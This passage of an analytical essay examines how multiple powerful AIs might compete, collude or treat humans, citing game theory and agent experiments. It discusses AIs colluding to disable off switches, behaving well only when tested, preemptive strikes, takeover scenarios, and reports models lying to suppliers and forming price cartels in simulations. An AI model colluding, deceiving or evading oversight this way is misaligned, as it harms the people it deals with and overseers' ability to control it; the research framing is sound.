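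The clearest evidence against lasting rivals is the speed at which OpenAI's models have been improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports the models' pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The evaluation group METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

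Loss does not convert simply to capability. But if a sevenfold speed-up applied to capability that had been doubling every nine months, the doubling time would drop to about 1.3 months. A three-month lead would then mean about 5 times the followers' capability, instead of 1.26 times. The gap would grow this much even if every developer sped up equally, unless the followers also shortened their three-month lag. Google's jump in October suggests that they sometimes can.

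### Copies, delegates and successors

The dominant AI might also create its own rivals, since it would want other AIs to do some of its work. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) argues that this prospect could stop a paperclip-making AI from seeking power at all. Gans starts from a model called the jungle, in which any agent can take everything that weaker agents own.

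People in the model have strengths from 0 to 1. The AI starts at 0 and can spend resources to reach strength y, which lets it rob everyone weaker than y. Suppose people own 10 units between them, spread evenly across the range of strengths. If reaching strength y costs 4y, the AI's net gain is 10y − 4y, so it does best by becoming the strongest agent and taking everything. If it costs 10y², the net gain is 10y − 10y², which is highest when y is 0.5, so the stronger half of the population keeps its property.

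So far the AI becomes stronger simply by paying for it. Gans then adds two assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

If the paperclip AI switched on an AI whose goal is power, it would face the same problem that people faced with the paperclip AI. The new AI would put everything into getting more power, and would be strong enough to take the paperclip AI's resources too, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on. It may still use research AIs, because they have no means of seizing anything. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, and so couldn't make people worse off.

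Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI told its delegate to hand over the resources and then stop, the delegate could never be certain that it had finished. If it thought there was even a small chance that it would need more power, it would keep going, possibly at the paperclip AI's expense.

This argument depends mostly on its first assumption. Gans accepts that it fails if an AI can learn to gain power itself while keeping its original goals. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a VoxEU article for a general audience, he adds that it fails if an AI can solve the control problem with complete confidence. He also says the greater risk may be a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

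The argument also applies better to a weak AI than to a dominant one. An AI that already controlled the power stations could give its delegates limited tools and switch the delegates off after each task. Delegating would be risky only when the AI needed a delegate stronger than itself.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions. He thinks an AI would find it about as hard as people do to give a more capable successor the right goals. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI would regard the outcome as a disaster.

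If the AI notices this danger before it learns how to pass on its goals, Salib expects it to stop improving itself until it has solved the problem. If it learns how to pass on its goals first, it has no reason to stop. He predicts that if AIs had their way, progress would level off for a time near human ability.

But developers can train a successor whether or not the current model approves. Coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI, as Rendall and colleagues note, and they help when asked. This suggests that an AI's reluctance would slow progress only if the AI had some control over its developers. It doesn't refute Salib, though, because coding agents may not have lasting goals that a successor could threaten.

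The AI could get around both arguments by making exact copies of itself. A copy has the same values, so the AI doesn't need to instill them through training, which could go wrong. Ngo made a modest version of this point in a comment on Neyer's *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), writing that an AI might not trust its copies completely but would trust them far more than the rest of the world. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to expect a dominant AI's copies to act as a single agent for most purposes.

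Copies of an AI with identical values don't always share an aim. Two copies that want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible have reason to cooperate, but if each wants to be the one that makes the most paperclips, they will compete for the same steel. Salib thinks training is more likely to produce the self-centred kind of goal, because developers usually reward a model for what it does itself. That may be too pessimistic, since developers can also reward a group of copies for their joint results.

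Copies can also stop being identical, because each will learn different things from its own work and the AI may want to upgrade some of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, argues that building a successor that shares your goals is not deeply different from keeping your own goals the same over time. An AI that avoids creating successors therefore still faces the problem of preserving its goals whenever it changes itself.

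*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that an agent that optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, though limited knowledge alone doesn't cause this. To illustrate, if each redesign preserved 99% of what the AI valued, only about 37% would be left after a hundred redesigns. An AI that understood this might check each new version against an old backup, which would slow the loss if the AI noticed the change.

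A dominant AI may also develop internal rivals as it grows. One of the conditions for Yudkowsky's global takeoff is that a very large AI can't move information fast enough to act as one mind, and splits into parts with local goals. This is not a severe limit on Earth, where signals can cross the planet in a fraction of a second. But a copy sent to the nearest star would be more than four years away by radio, and could change a great deal before anyone checked it. The dominant AI might therefore face few internal rivals while taking control of Earth, and more after spreading through space.

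A copy of the dominant AI that broke away would be a serious rival, because it would start with the same abilities and know how the original thinks. It could still lose if the original kept control of most of the computers.

### Agents it cannot see

A dominant AI on Earth might not be the strongest agent in the universe. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers the possibility of a "cosmic host", an agent or group of agents whose preferences prevail on the largest scales. It could include older civilisations, the superintelligences they built, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom suggests that the host might have norms for how newcomers should behave, and that people should want their AIs to respect those norms.

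Even a very small chance of punishment might matter to an AI, because some forms of restraint would require it to give up very little. If the AI thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that a hidden observer would take everything from it for harming people, that risk would outweigh the tiny share of the Sun's light it would lose by sparing Earth.

But nobody knows what such an observer would want. It might punish waste instead of cruelty, and an AI that considered the two equally likely would have no reason to change its plans. A distant civilisation would also be slow to respond, since one a million light years away could not see what had happened on Earth for a million years. The operators of a simulation could act at once, but the AI would have to infer their wishes from a world that shows no clear sign of them.

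## How AIs of similar strength would deal with each other and with humans

Rival AIs on Earth could affect a powerful AI much sooner than a distant civilisation could. They might fight it, restrain it or reach an agreement with it, and people could gain or lose from any of these.

### Striking first

Two evenly matched AIs have a good reason not to fight, because a war would destroy things that both of them want. But the advantage of striking first can outweigh this. Suppose they split resources worth 1 equally, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total and give the winner the rest. If an AI that attacks by surprise wins with probability f, an attack is worth 0.8f to it, and peace is worth 0.5. Attacking is therefore better for it than peace if f is above 62.5%.

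Below that level, fear can still start a war. If f is 60%, attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0.48, slightly less than peace. But an AI that holds back and is attacked can expect only 0.32, while if both attack at once, each can expect 0.4. With these figures, an AI does better to attack if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to attack. The rival can make the same calculation, so each also has to consider how much the other fears an attack.

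Rapid progress makes this worse, because it could give AIs a motive for preventive war more often than countries have one. Suppose each AI's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If one of two equal AIs doubles its strength, the other's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after three doublings it falls to 1/9. The other AI might attack to prevent the upgrade. A rival that expected this might upgrade in secret, and then every AI would have to wonder what upgrades the others were hiding.

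A. Nobody, writing under a pseudonym on the EA Forum, thinks that such a war is almost certain and that AIs would fight each other before turning on people. Killing everyone would take a huge physical operation on every continent, while one coordinated attack on an AI's software, data centres and backups might be enough to destroy it. People might notice only that an advanced AI project had failed for no clear reason. The essay also argues that a single AI built to hunt the others would force all of them to strike first.

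That last step doesn't follow. If one AI in twenty is a hunter, the other nineteen could do better by sharing warnings and defending one another than by attacking neighbours that are mostly peaceful. Backups also make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, which lowers f. Nuclear-armed submarines help keep the peace between states for a similar reason, since no attacker can be sure of finding them all. But a backup deters an attack only if the AI could also get enough computers to run it and hit back.

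A war between AIs could be terrible for people even if neither side meant them any harm, because both would want the same power stations and chip factories. Saklakov suggests that one misaligned AI might move against humans first to gain an advantage over another. Saklakov also conjectures that a single AI with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise a group of peaceful ones. This is unproven and probably depends on whether the peaceful AIs could stop the aggressor in time.

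### Checks among many AIs

The science-fiction writer David Brin thinks rivalry among AIs is the best protection people could have. Free societies restrain powerful people by setting them against one another in courts, markets, elections and science. Someone facing a brilliant and hostile lawyer can hire another lawyer instead of trying to outwit the first one alone. Brin wants people to rely on AIs to catch other AIs in the same way. He wants each AI to have a distinct, verifiable identity, so that it has a reputation to lose, and he would reward AIs that report wrongdoing.

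A lawyer works for his client because the client pays him and a court would punish him for secretly helping the other side. An AI that needed nothing from people and that no court could punish would have neither of these reasons to work for them.

Strong powers can also maintain a balance among themselves at the expense of weaker ones. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland three times between 1772 and 1795, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others. By contrast, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 because none of them wanted another to control it, and the guarantee lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. Both countries were weak and had powerful neighbours who distrusted each other, but Poland's neighbours found a way to divide it that suited all three.

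Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes a balance that people would design themselves. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out the case for it, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) applies it to large projects. Some AI systems would compete to propose plans and find faults in them, and people would choose a plan with advice from other systems. Specialised agents would carry out small parts of the plan while further systems monitored spending and progress, so people would not have to trust any one system with the whole job.

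They would have to prevent the systems from colluding, though. Drexler lists conditions that make this easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A scheme that works even if some refuse to join | A scheme that one refusal can ruin |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | A few limited channels |
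| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

Many of the conditions on the right are useful anyway. For example, a developer who wants reliable answers will often ask several different systems and have others check them for mistakes.

Variety among AI critics matters more than their number. Suppose twenty critics examine a harmful plan, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they are copies of one model with the same information, they will probably all do the same thing, so the chance stays at about 80% and it makes sense to count them as one critic.

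Yudkowsky doubts that such designs would hold. If twenty AIs much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is arrogant to expect a human-designed arrangement to stop them. The AIs would not need similar goals. If two AIs each value control of the universe at 1 and being switched off at 0, a coin toss for control is worth 0.5 to each, so both would rather disable the off switch and toss the coin. Only AIs with almost exactly opposite goals could not make such a deal. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to treat collusion as inevitable.

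Drexler and Yudkowsky have different kinds of AI in mind. Drexler's systems answer particular questions, see only the information people give them and keep no memory between problems, so they would have few chances to learn one another's goals. Yudkowsky's agents have long-term goals and can model one another. Drexler's approach looks promising for a large and varied group of systems that people still control. It is riskier with only two AIs, since each needs only the other's cooperation to collude, and it offers little protection against AIs that already run on their own computers.

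### Programs that read each other's code

Agreements between people often fail because neither side can be sure that the other will keep its word. AIs might be able to check by reading each other's code.

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two players who meet once and choose independently will both defect, even though each would get more if both cooperated.

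In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player instead submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose your opponent submits a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. You have three options:

| Your program | Your opponent's choice | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | 2 |
| A different program that defects | Defects | 0 |
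| A different program that cooperates | Defects | −1 |

Suppose you and an opponent each submit a program that can read the other's code, and your opponent's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Your best choice is to submit a copy, and then your opponent has no reason to change programs either. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. Neither player can cheat, because a program written to defect would have different code, and the other program would detect the difference before acting. Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Neither player can get more than 0 against such an opponent.

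This kind of cooperation is very fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy's code would make the two programs defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a world of such programs would be like a war between incompatible cliques.

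They solve this with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It is not obvious what two FairBots would do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The answer comes from a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb:

1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate."
2. If a proof of S exists, both FairBots will find it and cooperate, which makes S true.
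3. The system of arithmetic in which they search for proofs can itself prove step 2, that is, "if S is provable, then S is true."
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever such a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement.
5. A proof of S therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the arithmetic proves only true statements.

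The original FairBot could search for a proof forever. Critch showed that versions with a limit on the length of the proof can still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have verified many results about such programs in Lean.

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving anything about it. Two programs that simulated each other would normally never finish, because each simulation would start another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that avoids this. With a small probability it cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise it copies what its simulated opponent does. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, and the program loses an average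 of 0.05 per game against one that always defects, given the payoffs above.

Real AIs would rarely have complete information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs that had only partial information about their opponents. In one set of tests, a program cooperated if it assigned at least an 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. When the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium led to mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information to cooperate.

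They also prove that if each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. This is a serious problem for AIs that judge each other by tests, because an AI that recognised a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. Present AIs are neural networks with billions of numerical weights, and it is hard to tell from the weights what an AI will do. Even an AI that could do so would need to know that the other was running the version it had shown.

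Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The results do show that the reasons people often fail to trust each other, and have to rely on contracts, treaties and audits, need not apply to AIs. As Levine points out, the transparency that could help AIs keep agreements could also help them collude against people, who might be unable to detect the collusion.

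### Merging goals

Two AIs could also settle a conflict by agreeing to pursue a combination of their goals. They might build a third AI together, inspect it and then hand it their resources in stages, so that neither had to trust the other with everything at once.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants digits of pi. Each values all the available resources at 10 in total, but the paperclip AI cares mostly about metal and the pi AI mostly about energy:

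| | Value of all the metal | Value of all the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI | 8 | 2 |
| Pi AI | 3 | 7 |

The new AI would maximise

w × (value to the paperclip AI) + (1 − w) × (value to the pi AI)

where w is the paperclip AI's share of their combined strength. If w is 0.6, metal counts for 4.8 in the paperclip AI's hands and 1.2 in the pi AI's, so the paperclip AI gets it. Energy counts for 1.2 and 2.8, so the pi AI gets that. The AIs end up with 8 and 7. A war that destroyed a fifth of everything, with a 60% chance of victory for the paperclip AI, would be worth only 4.8 and 3.2 to them.

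But the formula can leave the weaker side with nothing. If w is 0.8, energy counts for 1.6 if the paperclip AI gets it and 1.4 if the pi AI does, so the paperclip AI gets everything. The pi AI could expect 1.6 from a war, so it would refuse to merge. The weights would therefore have to give each side at least as much as it could get by fighting, even if they didn't match the two sides' strengths exactly. An AI that is growing faster than its rival will also want to put off the merger until it can demand a larger weight.

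A merged goal could protect people if the AIs gave them even a tiny weight. Earth receives only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy, so that share would matter very little to an AI that wanted the energy, though it is worth nearly everything to people. If both sides measured value as a fraction of the most they could get, a weight of one in a billion would be enough to leave Earth its sunlight, but protecting Earth's metals might require a larger weight. The AIs would still need a reason to include people at all, since a weight of zero would leave people with nothing.

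### Training that ignores other agents

AIs can make such agreements only if they treat each other as agents who respond to what they do. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training methods discourage this. Developers mostly train AIs on fixed data and judge them by fixed tests. Trivedi and colleagues think this approach assumes that an AI's behaviour won't change the world it learns about, that the world will stay the same after the AI is released, and that other agents are just part of the surroundings for it to predict.

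In one imagined example, three competing reservation AIs in San Francisco make fake bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match demand that doesn't exist. Although each AI has done its own job well, hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation that exploits patterns in others' behaviour "self-undermining". The harder an AI exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and they have even more reason to if the AI is more capable.

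Some argue that a superintelligence couldn't predict how others would adapt to it, because no past data describe a world that already contains it, others may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't make people accept decisions they had no say in.

Competition may not eliminate uncooperative AIs. It tends to reward cooperation when agents meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish cheats. But developers can retrain an AI or deploy it through a front company, so a bad reputation may not follow it.

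These arguments are persuasive for AIs that other agents can resist, but less so for a dominant AI, which may have little reason to care how others respond. Training methods can also change, and an AI might learn after its release how to deal with other agents.

Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society chooses good arrangements and avoids bad ones. AIs could be bad at this process and still cooperate with each other in the narrower sense of the prisoner's dilemma. One example from Trivedi and colleagues is pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating, which helped the sellers at their customers' expense.

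### Whether law among AIs would protect humans

Peace among AIs would help people more if its rules also covered people, and Hanson expects that they could. He compares people living among far more capable AIs to retirees choosing a country, who don't need their neighbours to share their values or want their labour, as long as they respect their property. AIs would need laws against robbing one another. If they applied the same laws to people, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich economy.

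Yudkowsky thinks AIs would reach an agreement among themselves and leave people out, because superintelligences could each work out how the others think, while people couldn't do this with any of them. He adds that people who understood AIs that well wouldn't need several of them for protection, because they could make a reliable deal with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot, a more selective version of FairBot, gives this view some support. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits a program that cooperates with everyone. The researchers defend this by comparing such programs to a cold virus. The virus could have mutated and made you much sicker, but nobody thinks you should repay it for not doing so by infecting your friends. Someone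 who trusts an AI without being able to check it is in a similar position to the virus. People could ask another AI to do the checking, but they would then have to trust that one.

A legal system can protect property well for some people and badly for others. In 1823 the US Supreme Court held that Native Americans could sell their land only to the government, not to private buyers. American property law kept working for settlers after the ruling. AIs could similarly protect each other's property well and humans' property badly, and it would be easy to tell an AI from a human.

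Hanson's comparison with retirees suggests one reason AIs might not seize human property. People protect the property of the old partly because they expect to be old themselves, and AIs may expect to become obsolete. If capability keeps doubling, today's leading AI will be only 1/64 as capable as the leader six doublings from now, so it would benefit from a rule against robbing the weak. The rule could cover old AIs and exclude people, but one that protected every existing owner might be easier to agree on. If people and AIs owned companies together, AIs would also find it harder to seize human property without disrupting their own contracts. Yudkowsky's view becomes more plausible as AIs get better at binding one another by means other than law, because they would have less need for a legal system shared with people.

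### When the weakest side can tip the balance

Whether two AIs leave people out may also depend on whether either needs people as allies. Suppose the AIs have strengths of 48 and 47, people have 5, and any group with more than half the total wins. None of the three can win alone, but any two can win together, since even the two weakest have 52 between them. People are therefore as important to the result as either AI.

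Suppose two AIs have strengths of 60 and 35, and people have 5. The stronger AI wins alone, and people can't change the result by joining either side. The weaker AI can't change it either, although it is seven times as strong as people.

You can measure each side's bargaining power by imagining three sides joining a coalition one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and counting how often each side turns it into a majority. With strengths of 48, 47 and 5, the second to join always creates the majority, so each side does so in two of the six orders. With strengths of 60, 35 and 5, the strongest AI creates the majority in all six.

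In the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, Luxembourg had a vote that could not affect the result. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Community's council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal generally needed 12 votes to pass. The other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference.

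People could lose their influence even if the ratio between the two AIs' strengths never changed. Suppose both AIs double in strength every month while people stay at 5. After two months the strengths are 192, 188 and 5, and people can still decide which AI wins by choosing a side. After three months they are 384, 376 and 5, and the stronger AI can defeat its rival and people combined. It is still only about 2% stronger than its rival, but the difference between them is now 8, which is more than people's strength.

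The example leaves out chance. In a real conflict, a side with 52% of the total strength could still lose. If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the two sides' combined strength, people's help would raise the 47-strength AI's chance from about 49% to 52%, and the 35-strength AI's from about 37% to 40%. People would then matter a little in both cases, but never as much as an AI.

It also treats people as a single group, though they might divide between the two AIs. It counts only strength in a fight, so it ignores the possibility that an AI cares about people or needs them to run its power stations. People might also be able to move to a rival AI's territory, as in Thompson's model, without helping that AI win anything.

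People who can tip the balance between two AIs aren't guaranteed a share. If the AIs agree to split everything equally, people could offer one of them 70% and keep 30%. The other AI could then offer people 40% to change sides, and each new deal could be broken the same way. Barasz and colleagues leave a similar problem open. They can more easily imagine two agents that can read each other's code agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize by majority vote. If the AIs could bind themselves through their code and people could not, the two AIs might be the only pair able to make a lasting deal.

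People would also need a promise that the AI would keep after the war. If an AI with a strength of 48 defeated its rival with their help, it would face only people, with a strength of 5, and would no longer need them. Belgium's neutrality lasted as long as it did partly because the powers that guaranteed it remained rivals. Similarly, people would probably be safer if neither AI won.

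## What happens when today's unequal AI agents meet

Nobody can yet observe how a dominant AI treats weaker agents, but researchers have begun to have ordinary AI agents of different ability bargain and compete. The stronger agents usually get more, though often less than their position would allow. Whether they lie or fix prices seems to depend more on the particular model than on how capable it is.

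### Project Deal

The most realistic of these experiments is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's San Francisco employees traded their belongings through AI agents in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

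Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods afterwards. The employees did not know which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

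People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person took part in between five and six deals in the real market. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20, so having the weaker model cost people roughly a fifth of the median price, or an eighth of the mean.

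The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35. So part of Haiku's disadvantage came from asking for too little before any haggling began.

Price differences this large would be unlikely if the two models were equally good, occurring about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. But Anthropic assigned only the models at random, not the deals, so Opus may also have found keener buyers. If it did, the figures may overstate how well it haggles, though finding keen buyers is also a useful skill.

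Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap deserves less weight than the $2.45 gap Anthropic estimates for the same item. It is more than twice as large, so part of it probably reflects differences in what the agents were selling.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, though, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales could have cancelled out in the average. Satisfaction ratings, which don't have this problem, were only slightly higher for Opus, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

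Anthropic also asked people to rank the markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the result from Haiku, the weaker negotiator. This may be because getting something you want matters more than saving $2.45 on it. With only 28 people, the test could also have missed a real preference.

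Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who did so didn't pay less. This suggests that people with Haiku could not have closed the gap just by asking it to bargain harder.

Opus seems to have gained its advantage through ordinary haggling, and Anthropic reports no sign that it singled out weaker agents. Haiku's owners had told it what they would accept, so they may also have gained from most of their trades. But they got less of the benefit, as Sylvania does when it trades with Freedonia at a price Freedonia sets.

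The setting was friendly, since the participants were volunteers from an AI company who would meet their trading partners at work and were spending money that Anthropic had given them. Anthropic warns that companies might instead design listings to manipulate AI buyers, or hide instructions in them that make an agent act against its owner. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation in which agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay, was designed partly to study such weaknesses. Researchers can test attacks there without anyone losing real money.

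### Stronger bargainers and unused advantages

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between nine language models. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Each side had a discount factor, so delay reduced the value of a deal.

In one set of negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus, the total profit a deal creates for both sides.

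| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. Its advantage as a buyer was larger when the seller was weaker. Replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by 10.4 percentage points against a GPT-5-mini seller, but by only 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller.

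GPT-5.2 got better deals partly by holding out for longer. When it sold to GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds on average and it made $931. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, they lasted 2.03 rounds and it made $680. The two models reached agreement every time, and before counting the cost of delay, their deals created about as much value as deals between equals, but GPT-5.2 took a larger share of it.

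This pattern did not hold across companies. Qwen3-Max, the most capable Alibaba model in the study, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to leading models from OpenAI and Google. It did poorly as a seller even against itself, with a Qwen3-Max buyer taking 91.4% of the surplus. So a model can be very capable in general and still give away most of the surplus when it bargains.

Weak models also lost money by miscalculating their own profit, which required no deception by the other side. In 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest of three tiers, one side accepted a contract on which it could expect to lose money, despite instructions not to. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the top one.

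Models in a stronger bargaining position tended to use only part of their advantage. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, game theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but buyers got 40.2%. More patient buyers got 70.9% instead of the predicted 91%. Patience still affected the split more than model tier did.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models made even less use of a strong position. Some buyers and sellers had plenty of time and a good alternative if the talks failed, while others had little time and a poor alternative. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices. Models generally conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak, which is the opposite of what a good negotiator would do.

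Knowing what the other side wanted did not reliably help agents either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents information about their partner's preferences. The agents understood it early and accurately, but they often made concessions the partner valued without asking for something they themselves valued in return. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

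The models may have held back because they lacked skill, in which case better models should exploit their partners more, as GPT-5.2 did by waiting. But if training has given them a lasting preference for even splits, the restraint might survive as they improve. Liang and Xu's experiments can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in both skill and training. In either case, an agent that understands its opponent perfectly may still do little with that knowledge, so the argument that intelligence readily becomes power has a gap.

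### Competing vending machines

Bargaining over one contract leaves little room for long schemes. Models have more room in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where each runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three models did in six solo runs each and in four games against one another. Each model started its solo runs with $500. The table gives average final balances.

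| Model | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but competition roughly halved its lead. It finished $5,193 ahead of the lowest scorer when the models ran alone and $2,600 ahead when they competed. Four games are too few to be sure of the size of this effect. GPT-6 Sol could not drive the other two businesses out, and competition reduced its income by more than it reduced either of theirs.

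The three models did not form cartels in these games, but all of them deceived suppliers in the tests. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier had no way to check the claim and matched the invented price.

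Earlier Claude models also took advantage of their rivals. Futurism reported that in one contest Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to those that badly needed stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning to become a competitor's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

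The wholesale plan is the closest of these cases to the power a dominant AI might have. A competitor that buys all its stock from Fable can't cut prices without Fable's consent, and Fable can raise the competitor's costs whenever it likes. But the competitor could find another supplier. Fable would have had real control only if it could prevent that, or if the competitor failed to look for one.

Cooperation between models didn't necessarily benefit anyone else. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

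Such behaviour doesn't simply increase with ability. GPT-6 Astra had the best solo score, about $15,500, and Andon Labs never caught it lying, while GPT-6 Sol came second and lied. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests developers can greatly reduce one kind of misconduct in a single generation, though Opus 5.5 kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds to customers.

### Price-fixing without a word

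Models can also keep prices high without proposing a cartel. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) had four language models act as sellers of similar products. They set prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds and could not communicate, but they could see one another's past prices. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination.

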